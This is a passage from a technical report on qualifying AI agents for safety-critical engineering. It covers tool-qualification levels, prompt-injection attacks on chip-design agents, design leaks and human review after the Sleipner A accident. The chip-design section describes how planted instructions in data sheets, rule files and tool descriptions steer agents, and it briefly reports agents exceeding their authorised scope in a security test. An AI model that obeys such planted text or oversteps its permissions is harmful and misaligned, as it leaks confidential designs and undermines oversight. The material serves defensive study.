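| Runs the stress analysis, and the company drops its shake test as a result | Criterion 2, TQL-4 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 | No aviation qualification; TCL1 |

If the agent also wrote price quotations, that use would be TI1 and would need no qualification, even without a check, as long as nothing in the quotations reached the drawing.

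TQL-5 is too lenient for the stress analysis. Airborne software goes through several other checks, so it matters less if one tool misses an error. The stress analysis may be the only evidence that the bracket is strong enough. An agent may also use the calculated stress to choose the plate's thickness. In that case, an error in the analysis goes straight into the part, so criterion 1 fits better.

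Full checking is also harder to achieve than it appears from the table. Slotosch and colleagues rate the detection of each potential error separately, and the worst rating determines the tool's level. An engineer who takes the load from the specification will very probably notice a wrong load, which supports TD1. A glance at a picture of the supports might justify TD2. If nobody checks for vibration, that error gets TD3, which identifies the missing check and keeps the whole analysis at TCL3 however carefully the engineer checks the load.

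The result still depends on the assessors' judgment. ISO 26262 gives no percentages for "high" and "medium" confidence, and Siemens calls the detection rating subjective.

### Whether a language-model agent can qualify

In June 2026, a London workshop organised by ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, discussed whether an AI tool could qualify without human involvement. ELISA's slides, *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), list several doubts. The tool's results are probabilistic, while a qualified tool is expected to behave predictably. Users may not know how the supplier trained the model, how often it raises false alarms or misses errors, or why it reached a decision. The slides conclude that a person must stay involved until the qualification standard is updated.

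Variable output is probably the least fundamental of these obstacles. A company can make the answers much more repeatable by running the model on its own computers with fixed settings. But repeatable answers can still be wrong, as when an agent fixes the whole back face of the bracket in every analysis. Qualification also compares a tool with the process it replaces, and human reviewers vary from day to day too. Variation mainly weakens tests, because an agent that completes a task correctly once may fail it on the next run.

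Undisclosed training is a larger problem at the stricter levels. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) explains that the user is fully responsible for qualification, but that suppliers can help with a qualification kit, which may describe the tool's functions, internal data flow, error messages and test results. The supplier of a general language model cannot list everything the model does, so even a completely open supplier could hardly meet the TQL-4 requirements. The bracket agent's CAD function would need TQL-2, which is stricter than TQL-4.

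The automotive rules lead to a similar result, because three of their four methods work poorly for an AI agent, which leaves validation by testing. Experience from earlier use loses much of its value when the supplier replaces the model. The company cannot properly evaluate a development process that the supplier keeps secret. Standards for conventional software do not fit a language model, because it learns its behaviour from data instead of following a written design.

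Testing works well for many conventional tools. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes using a set of test cases to qualify an existing verification program under ISO 26262. It treats a subset of all possible cases as sufficient because the aim was to show that the tool was accurate. An engineer can often justify testing only a subset when a program has fixed rules, because inputs that follow the same path through the code get the same treatment. Nobody can reliably group a language model's inputs this way.

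The bracket agent therefore needs statistical evidence, and the required amount follows from the process it would replace. In the bracket's event tree with shared causes of failure (β = 0.2), the company releases about 0.26% of all designs with a flaw after a hand calculation and a review. If the agent is to work without those two checks, its own rate of flawed designs must be no higher. By the 3/n rule, this takes

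n ≈ 3 / 0.00264 ≈ 1,140

varied jobs without a failure, more than half a year's production at 2,000 brackets a year. The company can reuse the jobs and their correct answers for a later version of the agent. If it keeps adjusting the agent's instructions to the same jobs, however, the results will reveal less and less about new ones.

Frequent updates multiply this work. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), DO-330 allows a company to reuse a qualification without repeating any of it only if the tool's version, required level, documents, operational requirements and environment all stay the same. If the tool changes, an impact analysis determines which parts of the qualification remain valid. The developer of a conventional program may be able to show that a new menu does not affect the calculation. When a supplier retrains a language model, any answer may change,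 so the analysis gives little reason to skip tests. Siemens also rejects certificates that claim to cover all future versions of a tool.

The manufacturer could freeze the version by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. This would prevent unannounced updates, but the manufacturer would also miss improvements and still would not know how the model reaches its answers.

An agent with a narrow checking function is more likely to qualify. Suppose the agent only compares the surfaces held fixed in the analysis with the bolts on the drawing and reports any difference. By analogy with criterion 3, this would need TQL-5, which, unlike TQL-4, does not require a full description of the tool's functions. The company could plant wrong supports in old analyses and measure how many the agent finds. But if the CAD file labels the bolt holes, a short script can make the same comparison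 and is much easier to qualify.

### Standards and guidance by late 2026

International standards bodies had begun to address AI as a development tool, but the more specific rules were still drafts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three subjects: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI systems that help design and develop safety functions. The bracket agent resembles the third. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it describes risk factors, methods and processes but sets no requirements for a tool to meet.

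Its successor is the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, extends the third subject to AI that verifies safety functions. An agent that checks a stress analysis would therefore be closer to the scope of TS 22440 than to that of TR 5469. According to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. This appendix is the most direct treatment of the question, but the series was unfinished in spring 2026. The comment period for Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

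In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI safety in road vehicles. It mainly concerns AI built into the vehicle, so a company that uses an agent to design a conventional part still has to start from the tool rules in ISO 26262.

Aviation was in a similar position. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The draft covers aircraft systems that contain machine learning, not language models that help engineers develop ordinary systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and released a proposed third issue of its guidance in June 2026. EASA says the third issue adds techniques such as reinforcement learning and was open for comment for ten weeks. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate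 item in the agency's work for 2024 to 2027.

EASA's clearest statement on tools is in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. EASA (2026) writes that tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. An organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper describes the agency's approach and is not binding, but it applies the established principle to AI tools. EASA also warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, a stricter position than the one on ELISA's slides.

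### Verifying every output instead

Under this principle, the bracket manufacturer can leave the agent unqualified and qualify the tool that checks its work. In the aviation table, the agent's CAD function would need TQL-2 at software level B, but a program that only checks the resulting model would need only TQL-5. The program can be short, stay the same when the language model changes, and have test cases with known answers. For example, a script that calculates natural frequency must give half the frequency when the tester quadruples the mass.

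*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes a project that tried the arrangement on data for the European Train Control System, which supervises how fast and how far trains may run. Claude wrote a well-formed file for a simulated scenario. It passed the syntax checks, but the simulator rejected it on loading, so no invalid data entered the project. In the proposed full version, the language model suggests a change, a validation tool accepts or rejects it, and an engineer confirms the result. A log stores every suggestion and the tool's result, which would give an assessor evidence of how the company controls the AI.

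The paper documents one such rejection, so it shows that the arrangement can work but not how often it would miss an error. A validation tool cannot catch an error that no rule covers. The language model also wrote the project's rules, which creates a risk of common-cause failure, so the bracket manufacturer should have an engineer write or at least review the rules.

Software developers can use stronger checkers than mechanical designers can. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a program of the same name that searches for a sequence of steps that would make other software violate a stated property. Cordeiro is the program's lead developer. Language models now suggest repairs to faulty code, and ESBMC checks them. Its basic search covers only a limited number of steps, but another method can sometimes prove that the property always holds. No comparable proof exists that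 a bracket will survive in service, because its survival also depends on loads that the specification may omit.

Even a qualified checking tool must take the loads and supports from the specification, not from the agent's files. Slotosch and colleagues recommend independently developed tools as a general safeguard, but warn that two compilers may contain the same purchased component. Similarly, two stress programs that import the same mesh would share its faults.

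Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much easier it is than doing the work. A script can measure every hole in a finished CAD model within seconds if somebody has stated the requirements for each hole. But a fully independent stress analysis may take an engineer nearly as long as preparing the original. In that case the manufacturer gains little from using the agent for the analysis, and could have a conventional program prepare it from a fixed template while the agent writes the CAD model.

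## Attacks, permissions and confidential designs: agents in chip design

The methods described so far deal with mistakes, but someone may also try to make an agent fail. A supplier could hide an instruction in a data file, or a competitor could try to obtain an unreleased design. Chip design is a useful case because its commercial agents already run several design programs in sequence, and a company can rarely correct a chip's circuits after manufacture.

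Chip designers describe a circuit's behaviour in a language such as Verilog, which resembles a programming language. A synthesis program turns the description into a network of logic gates. Other programs place the gates, route the wires between them and check the layout against the factory's rules. The company then sends the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. Each program works from the files the previous one wrote, so a malicious change made early can end up in the finished chip.

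### A commercial agent and its maker's claims

In March 2026, Siemens launched the Fuse EDA AI Agent for electronic design automation (EDA), the software used to design chips and circuit boards. According to Siemens (2026), a supervisor agent plans the work and assigns it to worker agents, which help write and test the circuit description, place and route the gates, and fix violations of the factory's rules. If a step fails, the system tries to recover on its own. It connects to design programs through the Model Context Protocol and also accepts other suppliers' tools. According to Verdantix's *Why Semiconductor Design Is Ground Zero For AI-Accelerated Engineering*, Cadence and Synopsys are building similar agents with the chip maker NVIDIA.

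Siemens claims that the product has access roles, which limit what people can open or change according to their jobs; audit trails, which record what happened; and human checkpoints, where the agent waits for a person. Siemens also says that the system can run on computers with no outside network connection. In July, Siemens (2026) added that NVIDIA's OpenShell, software for running agents securely, would make the system more secure and easier to audit.

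These are the maker's claims, and the launch announcement contains no test results. Automation World's *Siemens Releases Domain-Scoped AI Agent for Electronics Manufacturing Workflows* (2026) repeats them without an independent test. A buyer should find out whether each worker agent has its own access rights, whether the audit trail records refused requests, and who can switch off a checkpoint.

### Instructions hidden in engineering files

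In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The model receives the user's request and this material as one text, with no reliable boundary between them. A person who opens the same material may not notice the instructions. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) explains that web pages for sharing code can contain text that agents receive but human readers can't see.

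A chip-design agent may read data sheets, error logs, purchased circuit blocks and the factory's design rules. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of the field, lists malicious rule files among the threats. If someone removed the rule for the minimum distance between wires, a layout with a short circuit could pass the design-rule check.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested prompt injection on industrial documents. Five language models carried out six tasks, such as writing an inspection report from an inspector's notes or extracting product data from a data sheet. The planted instructions were to ignore part of the task, omit information, change a fact, break the required format or reveal something confidential. Of 3,000 attempts, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. The success rate was 57.0% when the instruction was in the source document, where a supplier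 could put it, and 73.2% when it was in the prompt.

Success rates ranged from 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model (the paper gives two different version names for it) to 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, so the average is a poor guide to any particular agent. Three of the five models were small and open-weight, and a company would probably choose a stronger model for chip design.

The most effective attack was to plant a false claim that a figure was wrong and needed changing. It succeeded in 45% of attempts against Claude and in every attempt against GPT-4o. Watson and colleagues suggest that such a request looks like ordinary work, since users often ask models to correct a number. A stronger model that refuses suspicious commands may so still accept a false correction, such as a wrong supply voltage.

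The documents were synthetic, and none of the tasks involved chip layouts. Watson and colleagues counted successes by searching the output for expected words, and they did not test how well the models performed the same tasks without an attack. The experiment shows that engineering documents can carry such attacks, but its percentages do not apply to Siemens' agent.

### Permissions wider than the task

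The damage from a planted instruction depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agentic AI* reports that tool suppliers and large chipmakers are still unsure how much freedom to give agents. Venkatesan says in *Agentic AI Raises Security Challenges in Chip Design* that current systems keep agents within fixed limits and give them the same access rights as the human user.

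Giving an agent the same access rights as its user stops it from opening files that the user could not open, but it can still leave the agent with far more access than it needs. An engineer may have access to 20 projects because she works on all of them over a year, but an agent repairing one layout needs only one project, and probably only one part of it. The engineer would ignore an instruction in a data sheet to copy the other 19 projects, but the agent might follow it.

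Some combinations of permissions are especially dangerous. *GitInject* (2026), a study of agents in software development, warns about agents that can see private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. In chip design, an agent with all three permissions could read a planted instruction in a supplier's file and send the supplier a confidential circuit. Removing any one of the three would prevent this attack.

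Tools can introduce untrusted content too, because an agent reads a description of each tool before deciding how to use it. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) studied 67,057 servers that offer tools through the protocol. It found that misleading descriptions can steer a model towards an attacker's goal, and that the surrounding software carries out the resulting calls without independently verifying them. The study's scanner identified 833 vulnerable servers and 18 with suspicious descriptions. These servers came from public registries, so the figures do not describe a chip company's internal tools, but they are still a good reason to approve each outside tool before connecting it to an agent.

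Agents can also exceed their authorised scope without an attacker, as OpenAI's agents did during a security test in July 2026, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Each worker agent should therefore get only the rights its current task requires, and lose them when the task ends. This principle of least privilege is harder to apply across companies. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) notes that developers have yet to demonstrate standard handovers between agents that enforce least privilege without exposing the factory's process data or confidential designs. It also calls for clear rules on who may override a tool's verdict or authorise an irreversible step. The most important irreversible step in chip design is tape-out, so the agent should not have the right to start it.

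### Leaks of confidential designs

An agent can leak a design by sending the file to someone. A model can also leak a design it learned in training, even without access to the file. This second risk arises when a company fine-tunes a model, or trains it further, on the company's own designs so that it writes better circuit descriptions.

In *VeriLeaky*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.1-8B on public examples and 703 of their own circuit modules. They then asked it to write each module and compared the answers with the originals. In the version that wrote the best code, about 38% of the answers were similar enough in structure to count as leaks. The team also used a program to check whether the answers behaved the same way as the originals. On average, 18% to 47% of the points compared in each module matched, depending on the training and output settings.

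The test was deliberately a worst case, because the requests used the same wording as the training instructions, which an outsider would not normally know. Some of the similarity may also come from common design practice, since a model fine-tuned only on the public examples reproduced the function of some modules it had never seen.

Wang and colleagues tried to protect the modules with logic locking, which alters a circuit so that it works correctly only with a secret key. For the best version of the model, this reduced the average match in behaviour by 9.6 percentage points. It also lowered the share of acceptable code by an average of 10.8 points. The confidential modules had raised that share by 5 to 11 points, depending on how many attempts the model had at each task, so locking removed about as much benefit as the modules had added.

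A company that plans to let customers use its fine-tuned model should first measure how much its confidential designs improve the results. If the gain is small, leaving the most valuable designs out of the training data is simpler than trying to disguise them. If the company needs those designs in the training data, it can limit the model to employees who already have access to them.

### Why an attacker has no fixed failure rate

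Probabilistic risk assessment adds up possible events. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, write the total risk per year as

R = Σ fᵢcᵢ,

where fᵢ is how often event i happens in a year and cᵢ is the harm each time. They consider this approach impractical for systems built on language models, particularly against adversaries who adapt. A worn bearing does not look for the least protected machine, but an attacker does, so each fᵢ changes when the company changes its defences.

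Suppose an attack through supplier files would succeed 10% of the time and an attack through tool descriptions would succeed 8% of the time. The company adds a filter that lowers the success rate through supplier files to 1%. If attacks arrived at random and equally often by both routes, the average success rate would fall from 9% to 4.5%. But an attacker who chooses the better route would switch to tool descriptions, so the rate would fall only from 10% to 8%.

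Tests with a fixed set of attacks have the same weakness. If 300 test attacks all fail, the 3/n rule seems to put the success rate below 1%, but the rule assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) reports that, with one detector in place, none of the fixed attacks in a standard test succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but 8.0% succeeded when the attacks were adapted to the defence.

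Attackers can also learn about the agent before they act. In the contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants saw the agent's earlier conversation and some of the tools it had used before writing their attacks. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of programming agents, found that attack success rates differed by up to 4.5 times depending on the task the user had assigned. Agents were vulnerable when running tests because they treated planted files as part of the test equipment and seldom raised an alarm, so an attacker who knew this could wait for a test run.

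Repetition also helps the attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). After one success, the attacker can reuse the same file against every company that runs the same agent.

Testing agents with simulated attacks is still worthwhile. When an attack succeeds, the company learns of a weakness it can repair, and running the same attacks on two agents can help it choose between them. But a low attack success rate should not justify giving an agent permission to start tape-out.

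### Strategies that need no probabilities

Gutfraind and Bier draw on a catalogue that Gutfraind published in 2023. It contains more than 100 strategies for reducing risk without a reliable estimate of its size. The strategies come from engineering, medicine, management and other fields. A later study applied the catalogue to a language-model system that invented facts. It judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. The project's developers had already considered or used another 31%. The study supports the catalogue as a source of ideas, but it did not cover attacks, so it does not show that the strategies stop attackers.

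A safety margin makes a system stronger than its expected load requires. In a chip that runs at one gigahertz, a signal typically has 1,000 picoseconds to arrive. If the company accepts only calculated delays of up to 900 picoseconds, the chip still works when a tampered data file makes every delay appear 10% shorter than it is. A file that makes delays appear 20% shorter would exceed the margin, because a reported delay of 900 picoseconds would mean an actual delay of 1,125. The margin forces the attacker to make a larger change, which is easier to notice. It does not help against an extra circuit that leaks data and meets all the timing limits.

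Compartments stop damage from spreading. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a strict version, in which once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The chip company could give supplier files to a reading agent that has no access to the design or the network. This agent would return only values in a fixed form, such as a supply voltage between 0.6 and 1.2 volts, and an ordinary program would reject anything else. A second agent would use the values to change the design without seeing the original file.

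A false voltage within the permitted range would still pass the check, so the program should compare it with a second source, as Watson and colleagues recommend. The arrangement also makes the agents less useful. If a supplier adds a genuine warning that does not fit the form, the reading agent cannot pass it on, so an engineer has to read the data sheet. Siemens' design needs particular care because a supervisor that receives free text from every worker could carry an instruction from one compartment into another.

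Safe failure means a system enters a harmless state when something goes wrong. If a file fails its check or the audit trail stops recording, the chip-design agent should lose its right to change files, and the last approved version of the design should remain in force until an engineer decides what to do. Automatic recovery has to respect this rule. The agent may restart a crashed simulation, but it should not look for another way in after being refused access. Software outside the model should enforce these limits, as with the constraints derived from STPA. An attacker could still trigger repeated stops to delay tape-out, so the company needs engineers who can investigate them quickly.

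Several lines of defence are useful only if one attack cannot defeat them all, as with layers of protection. After synthesis, for example, an equivalence check can prove that the gates implement the circuit description. The check would expose a circuit that the synthesis program had added, but not one that the agent had already written into the description. The company therefore also needs an engineer to review the agent's changes to it.

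The checking programs can be targets themselves. In *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) examined attacks through the components of chip-design software, but did not consider AI agents. They identified 717 possible attacks, rated 60 of them highly feasible and carried out three on open-source design programs. The total depends on how finely they divided the attacks, so it does not measure likelihood. If the synthesis program and the equivalence checker share a compromised component, both may fail. The company could run the final check on a separate computer, with another supplier's program and a protected copy of the approved description.

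Gutfraind and Bier warn that overlapping safety systems add cost and complexity and can create new ways to fail, as happened in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Watson and colleagues observed a small example of this when Claude noticed a planted passage containing a confidential reference number and warned about it, but included the number in the warning, which was part of the document it was producing. The chip company should send security warnings to a restricted log and keep them out of files that go to suppliers.

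The company can start by denying the agent permission to start tape-out and cutting its outside network connection. Both measures work even if nobody notices an attack and the language model fails to recognise a malicious instruction. The company does not need to estimate how often attacks occur before adopting them.

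## Human review and legal responsibility: the Sleipner A platform

Most safeguards described so far depend at some point on an engineer who checks a result and signs it. The loss of the Sleipner A platform in 1991 shows how a wrong analysis can pass several such checks. Norwegian Contractors, an experienced builder of concrete platforms, made the error with conventional finite-element software, not AI, while designing the platform for Statoil, Norway's state oil company.

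### How the platform sank

Sleipner A was meant to produce gas in the North Sea. Its 110-metre-high concrete base consisted of 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to carry the deck. Between the cells were 32 small triangular spaces called tricells. As Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) explain in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, the tricells were open at the top and filled with seawater when the builders lowered the base, so their walls had to withstand the water's pressure.

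On 23 August 1991 the builders were lowering the platform's base into a fjord near Stavanger to fit the deck. When the base was about five metres short of the planned depth, a tricell wall cracked, and water poured into a shaft faster than the pumps could remove it. Wackers (2004) reports in *Resonating Cultures* that the base sank in 18 minutes, but all 22 people on board escaped. The structure was worth $180 million, and Collins and colleagues put the total loss at about $700 million.

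The simulation had greatly underestimated the shear force in the tricell walls, the force that pushes one part of a wall sideways past the next. Wackers puts the underestimate at 43%, NAFEMS, an association of simulation engineers, at about 45%, and an excerpt from the investigation by the research institute SINTEF at 47%, so the real force was between 1.75 and 1.9 times the calculated one. Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that Norwegian Contractors blamed the same analysis after its own investigation, and that full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed the cause.

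A second error made the first one worse: the design rules overestimated the strength of the wall. They predicted that it would fail under 120 metres of water, but it failed under about 65. It should have carried 70 metres safely, so with a safety factor of 1.5 it should not have failed below 105 metres.

The failed part of the wall also had no stirrups, the steel bars that run through a wall's thickness and help it resist shear. The stirrups stopped just below the crack. Collins and colleagues calculated that taller rows of stirrups would have let the wall resist about 20 metres more water. The platform would then have survived the lowering, but with much less margin than the design required. The University of Toronto members of that group worked on the case for the firm that had designed the reinforcement.

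A short hand calculation can expose an error of this kind. If water presses evenly on a wall with pressure p, and the wall spans a distance L between two equal supports, the shear force at each end is

V = pL / 2

per unit of wall height. At a depth of 70 metres, p is about 0.7 MPa. For an illustrative span of 4 metres, V is 1,400 kilonewtons per metre of height, whereas a simulation with a 45% error would give 770. The real force does not depend on how an engineer divides the wall into elements, because the two ends together have to carry the whole load. A gap this large therefore points to an error in the simulation, such as an unsuitable mesh. Collins and colleagues recommend always doing such calculations. The engineers who designed the replacement platform did most of their work by hand, since correcting the software would have taken too long.

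### Why the reviews missed the error

Engineers checked parts of the original design by hand, but the software selected those parts by finding where the calculated force came closest to the calculated strength. Because it underestimated the force and overestimated the strength at the ends of the tricell walls, it did not select them. This was a common-cause failure, since the error in the analysis also kept the weak point out of the hand check.

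One outside reviewer, the verification company Veritec, came close to finding the error when it warned that long, narrow elements in the mesh could make the results inaccurate. The design team asked two consultants to examine the distorted elements, then corrected some and kept those in the tricells. The angles of these elements were 13 and 26 degrees away from a right angle, within the 45 degrees that a software handbook accepted. But Wackers notes that Veritec was concerned about the ratio of length to width, which the handbook's limit on angles did not address.

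The team had also filled in the sharp corners of the tricells, which shortened the walls and reduced the number of elements across each wall from six to four. Colleagues considered this a smart solution, and the engineers concluded only after the accident that six had been the right number.

Trust in the software and concern about cost limited the review further. Statoil wanted its own staff to spend fewer hours on checking, and Veritec examined only the documents that Statoil selected. Some of the results appeared in printed reports, and the rest went as data directly to the firm that designed the reinforcement. That firm discussed a minimum amount of steel at every level, which might have saved the platform. The idea was not adopted because of the extra cost and weight, the lack of space in the walls, and confidence in the calculations.

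Wackers argues that nobody made an error by the standards of the time, because each decision was a reasonable judgement that looks wrong only in hindsight, though a professor he interviewed said that any second-year student with a slide rule would have noticed the problem. Wackers is not an engineer, and he relies partly on interviews with the designers and on a report they wrote in their own defence. He explains well why each decision seemed acceptable, but the designers could have seen at the time that nobody had independently calculated the force in a wall that kept the sea out.

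Sleipner A shows that a company should not count signatures as separate checks if everyone who signs has relied on the same analysis. A single accident cannot show how often reviews fail, and this one provides no evidence on whether agents make such errors more or less often than engineers. An agent would make an investigation harder in one respect. Wackers could still ask the engineers about their choices more than ten years later, while a company that investigates an agent's mesh has only the records it kept.

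### Automation bias in experts

Trust in familiar software can turn into automation bias, the habit of accepting its results too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data and could correct an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

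Experience gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
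|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers invented the suggestions, so these figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice and do not predict the error rate in a hospital. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer.

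An engineer who signs a stress report has something to lose if it is wrong, and so should review it better than an online worker would. But radiologists also know how much harm a mistake can do, and they can still be biased, so a company should measure the bias in its own reviewers instead of assuming that professional pride removes it.

### How well people check engineering answers

The most direct evidence from engineering comes from *VArsity* (2025), in which 30 power engineering students had to find three errors in a solution by ChatGPT. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Overall, they found 56% of the errors. One student solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's answer, got the same wrong result, and then did not know how to continue. Solving the problem independently therefore helps only if the reviewer is able to solve it correctly.

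Students may not notice this limit. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 survey of a statics course at Boston University in which 84.2% of respondents said they could judge whether an AI-generated solution was correct. Nobody tested whether they could, and they were not the students who checked ChatGPT's power calculations.

In a survey of practising engineers by the website Omni Calculator, *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), 89% said they verify every AI result, but only 52% said they use rough hand calculations to do so. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so these answers are weak evidence of how engineers actually check AI results.

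Errors in simulations can be hard for reviewers to see. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested language models on writing simulations of mechanical systems. On average, the eight best open-weight models failed to produce a simulation that ran in 9.9% of tasks, and in another 17.1% they produced one that ran but contained a physical or kinematic error. The best commercial model also uncovered human mistakes in the test material, about as many as it made itself on the two easier levels of the test.

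Better agents may make the reviewer's job harder. The American Society of Civil Engineers quotes Dan Reynolds of the engineering firm Walter P Moore, who expects that when an agent is right 98% of the time, the remaining 2% will be harder to find. A reviewer would read 49 sound reports for every faulty one, and it is difficult to stay suspicious for that long.

Showing people less of the agent's work may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people who saw a model's two most likely answers with people who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing them. On the hardest questions, seeing the answers improved people's accuracy when the model was right but did not meaningfully improve it when the model was wrong. However, the people who did not see the answers were not significantly better on the questions the model got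 wrong. Hiding the agent's result avoids one source of bias, but it does not give reviewers knowledge they lack.

### More work than reviewers can read

Even a good reviewer needs time to check the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that told its developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes. The volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

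| Share of all code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment doubled. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and the AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many repairs within two weeks. He et al. caution that these measures of quality miss many defects and that their study covered one company with favourable conditions. A bracket manufacturer would have even less warning, because fatigue cracks can take months to appear.

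*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Some contributors may get less review whatever tools they use, so AI use may not be the only reason for the gap.

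A company also cannot assume that an AI reviewer makes up for the lost human attention. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems, but did not help them find more serious ones or save them time.

Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes their review worthwhile. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found potentially precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the decline.

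Part of the skill that engineers risk losing is the kind of judgement Sleipner's designers used when they chose their mesh. *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment* (Prevatt, 2026) questions the assumption that engineering consists of separate tasks that a firm can automate one by one. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) had already called for more teaching of basic structural mechanics. A reviewer who has never estimated a shear force by hand will not notice when a computer has underestimated it by nearly half.

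### What an assessor can record

"An engineer reviews the report" is too vague to support a risk assessment. An assessor can replace it with five records, shown here for the pump bracket.

| Record | What to write down | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer time | Minutes per report, and the share of approvals without a comment | Output rises and minutes per report fall |
| Independence | The engineer's own loads, supports and stress estimate, dated before the agent's report was opened | The engineer copies the inputs from the report |
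| Competence | The engineer's last analysis without the agent, and experience with vibrating machines | No unaided analysis in the past year |
| Seeded errors | The share of planted errors found, with wrong and missing items counted separately | The engineer finds wrong numbers but no missing load cases |
| Authority to refuse | Every refusal, and who overruled it | No refusals, or managers overrule most of them |

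The manufacturer can use the time record to forecast how long engineers will have for each review. For example, an engineer might now spend 45 minutes on each report. If output grows by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by 1.5, as in the software company, about 22 minutes will remain for each report (45 × 1.5 / 3.1). Before introducing the agent, the manufacturer should decide whether that is enough time for a proper review. If it is not, the manufacturer has to limit the number of brackets or hire more reviewers.

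Recording the engineer's estimate first also lets a company measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a measure that counts how often people give up a correct judgement after seeing a wrong suggestion. If a reviewer first wrote that four bolts hold the bracket and then approved an analysis with the whole back face fixed, that would count as one case.

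Reviewers should also judge a design independently of its author's reputation. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), developers reviewed code with randomly assigned labels. The author's stated seniority influenced their ratings, but a label disclosing AI use did not. A manufacturer should therefore not expect an "AI-generated" stamp to make reviewers more careful, but could withhold the name of the engineer who ran the agent.

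Seeded-error tests are most effective when mixed into ordinary work, because reviewers pay more attention when they know they are being tested. The manufacturer could plant one faulty report among every 50, or 40 a year at 2,000 brackets a year. A reviewer who finds 36 has a detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 76% to 97%. Some planted reports should omit information, such as the pump's running speed, because a test with only wrong numbers would miss the bracket's actual weakness. The release system must block every planted report so that a missed one cannot reach the workshop.

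The number of refusals helps show whether the review is working. If 3% of the agent's designs are faulty, 2,000 reports a year should lead to about 60 refusals. A reviewer who refused none has probably missed errors or felt unable to report them. A reviewer with the authority to refuse also needs the authority to request more documents, which Veritec lacked when Statoil chose the documents Veritec could see.

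### Who answers for the design

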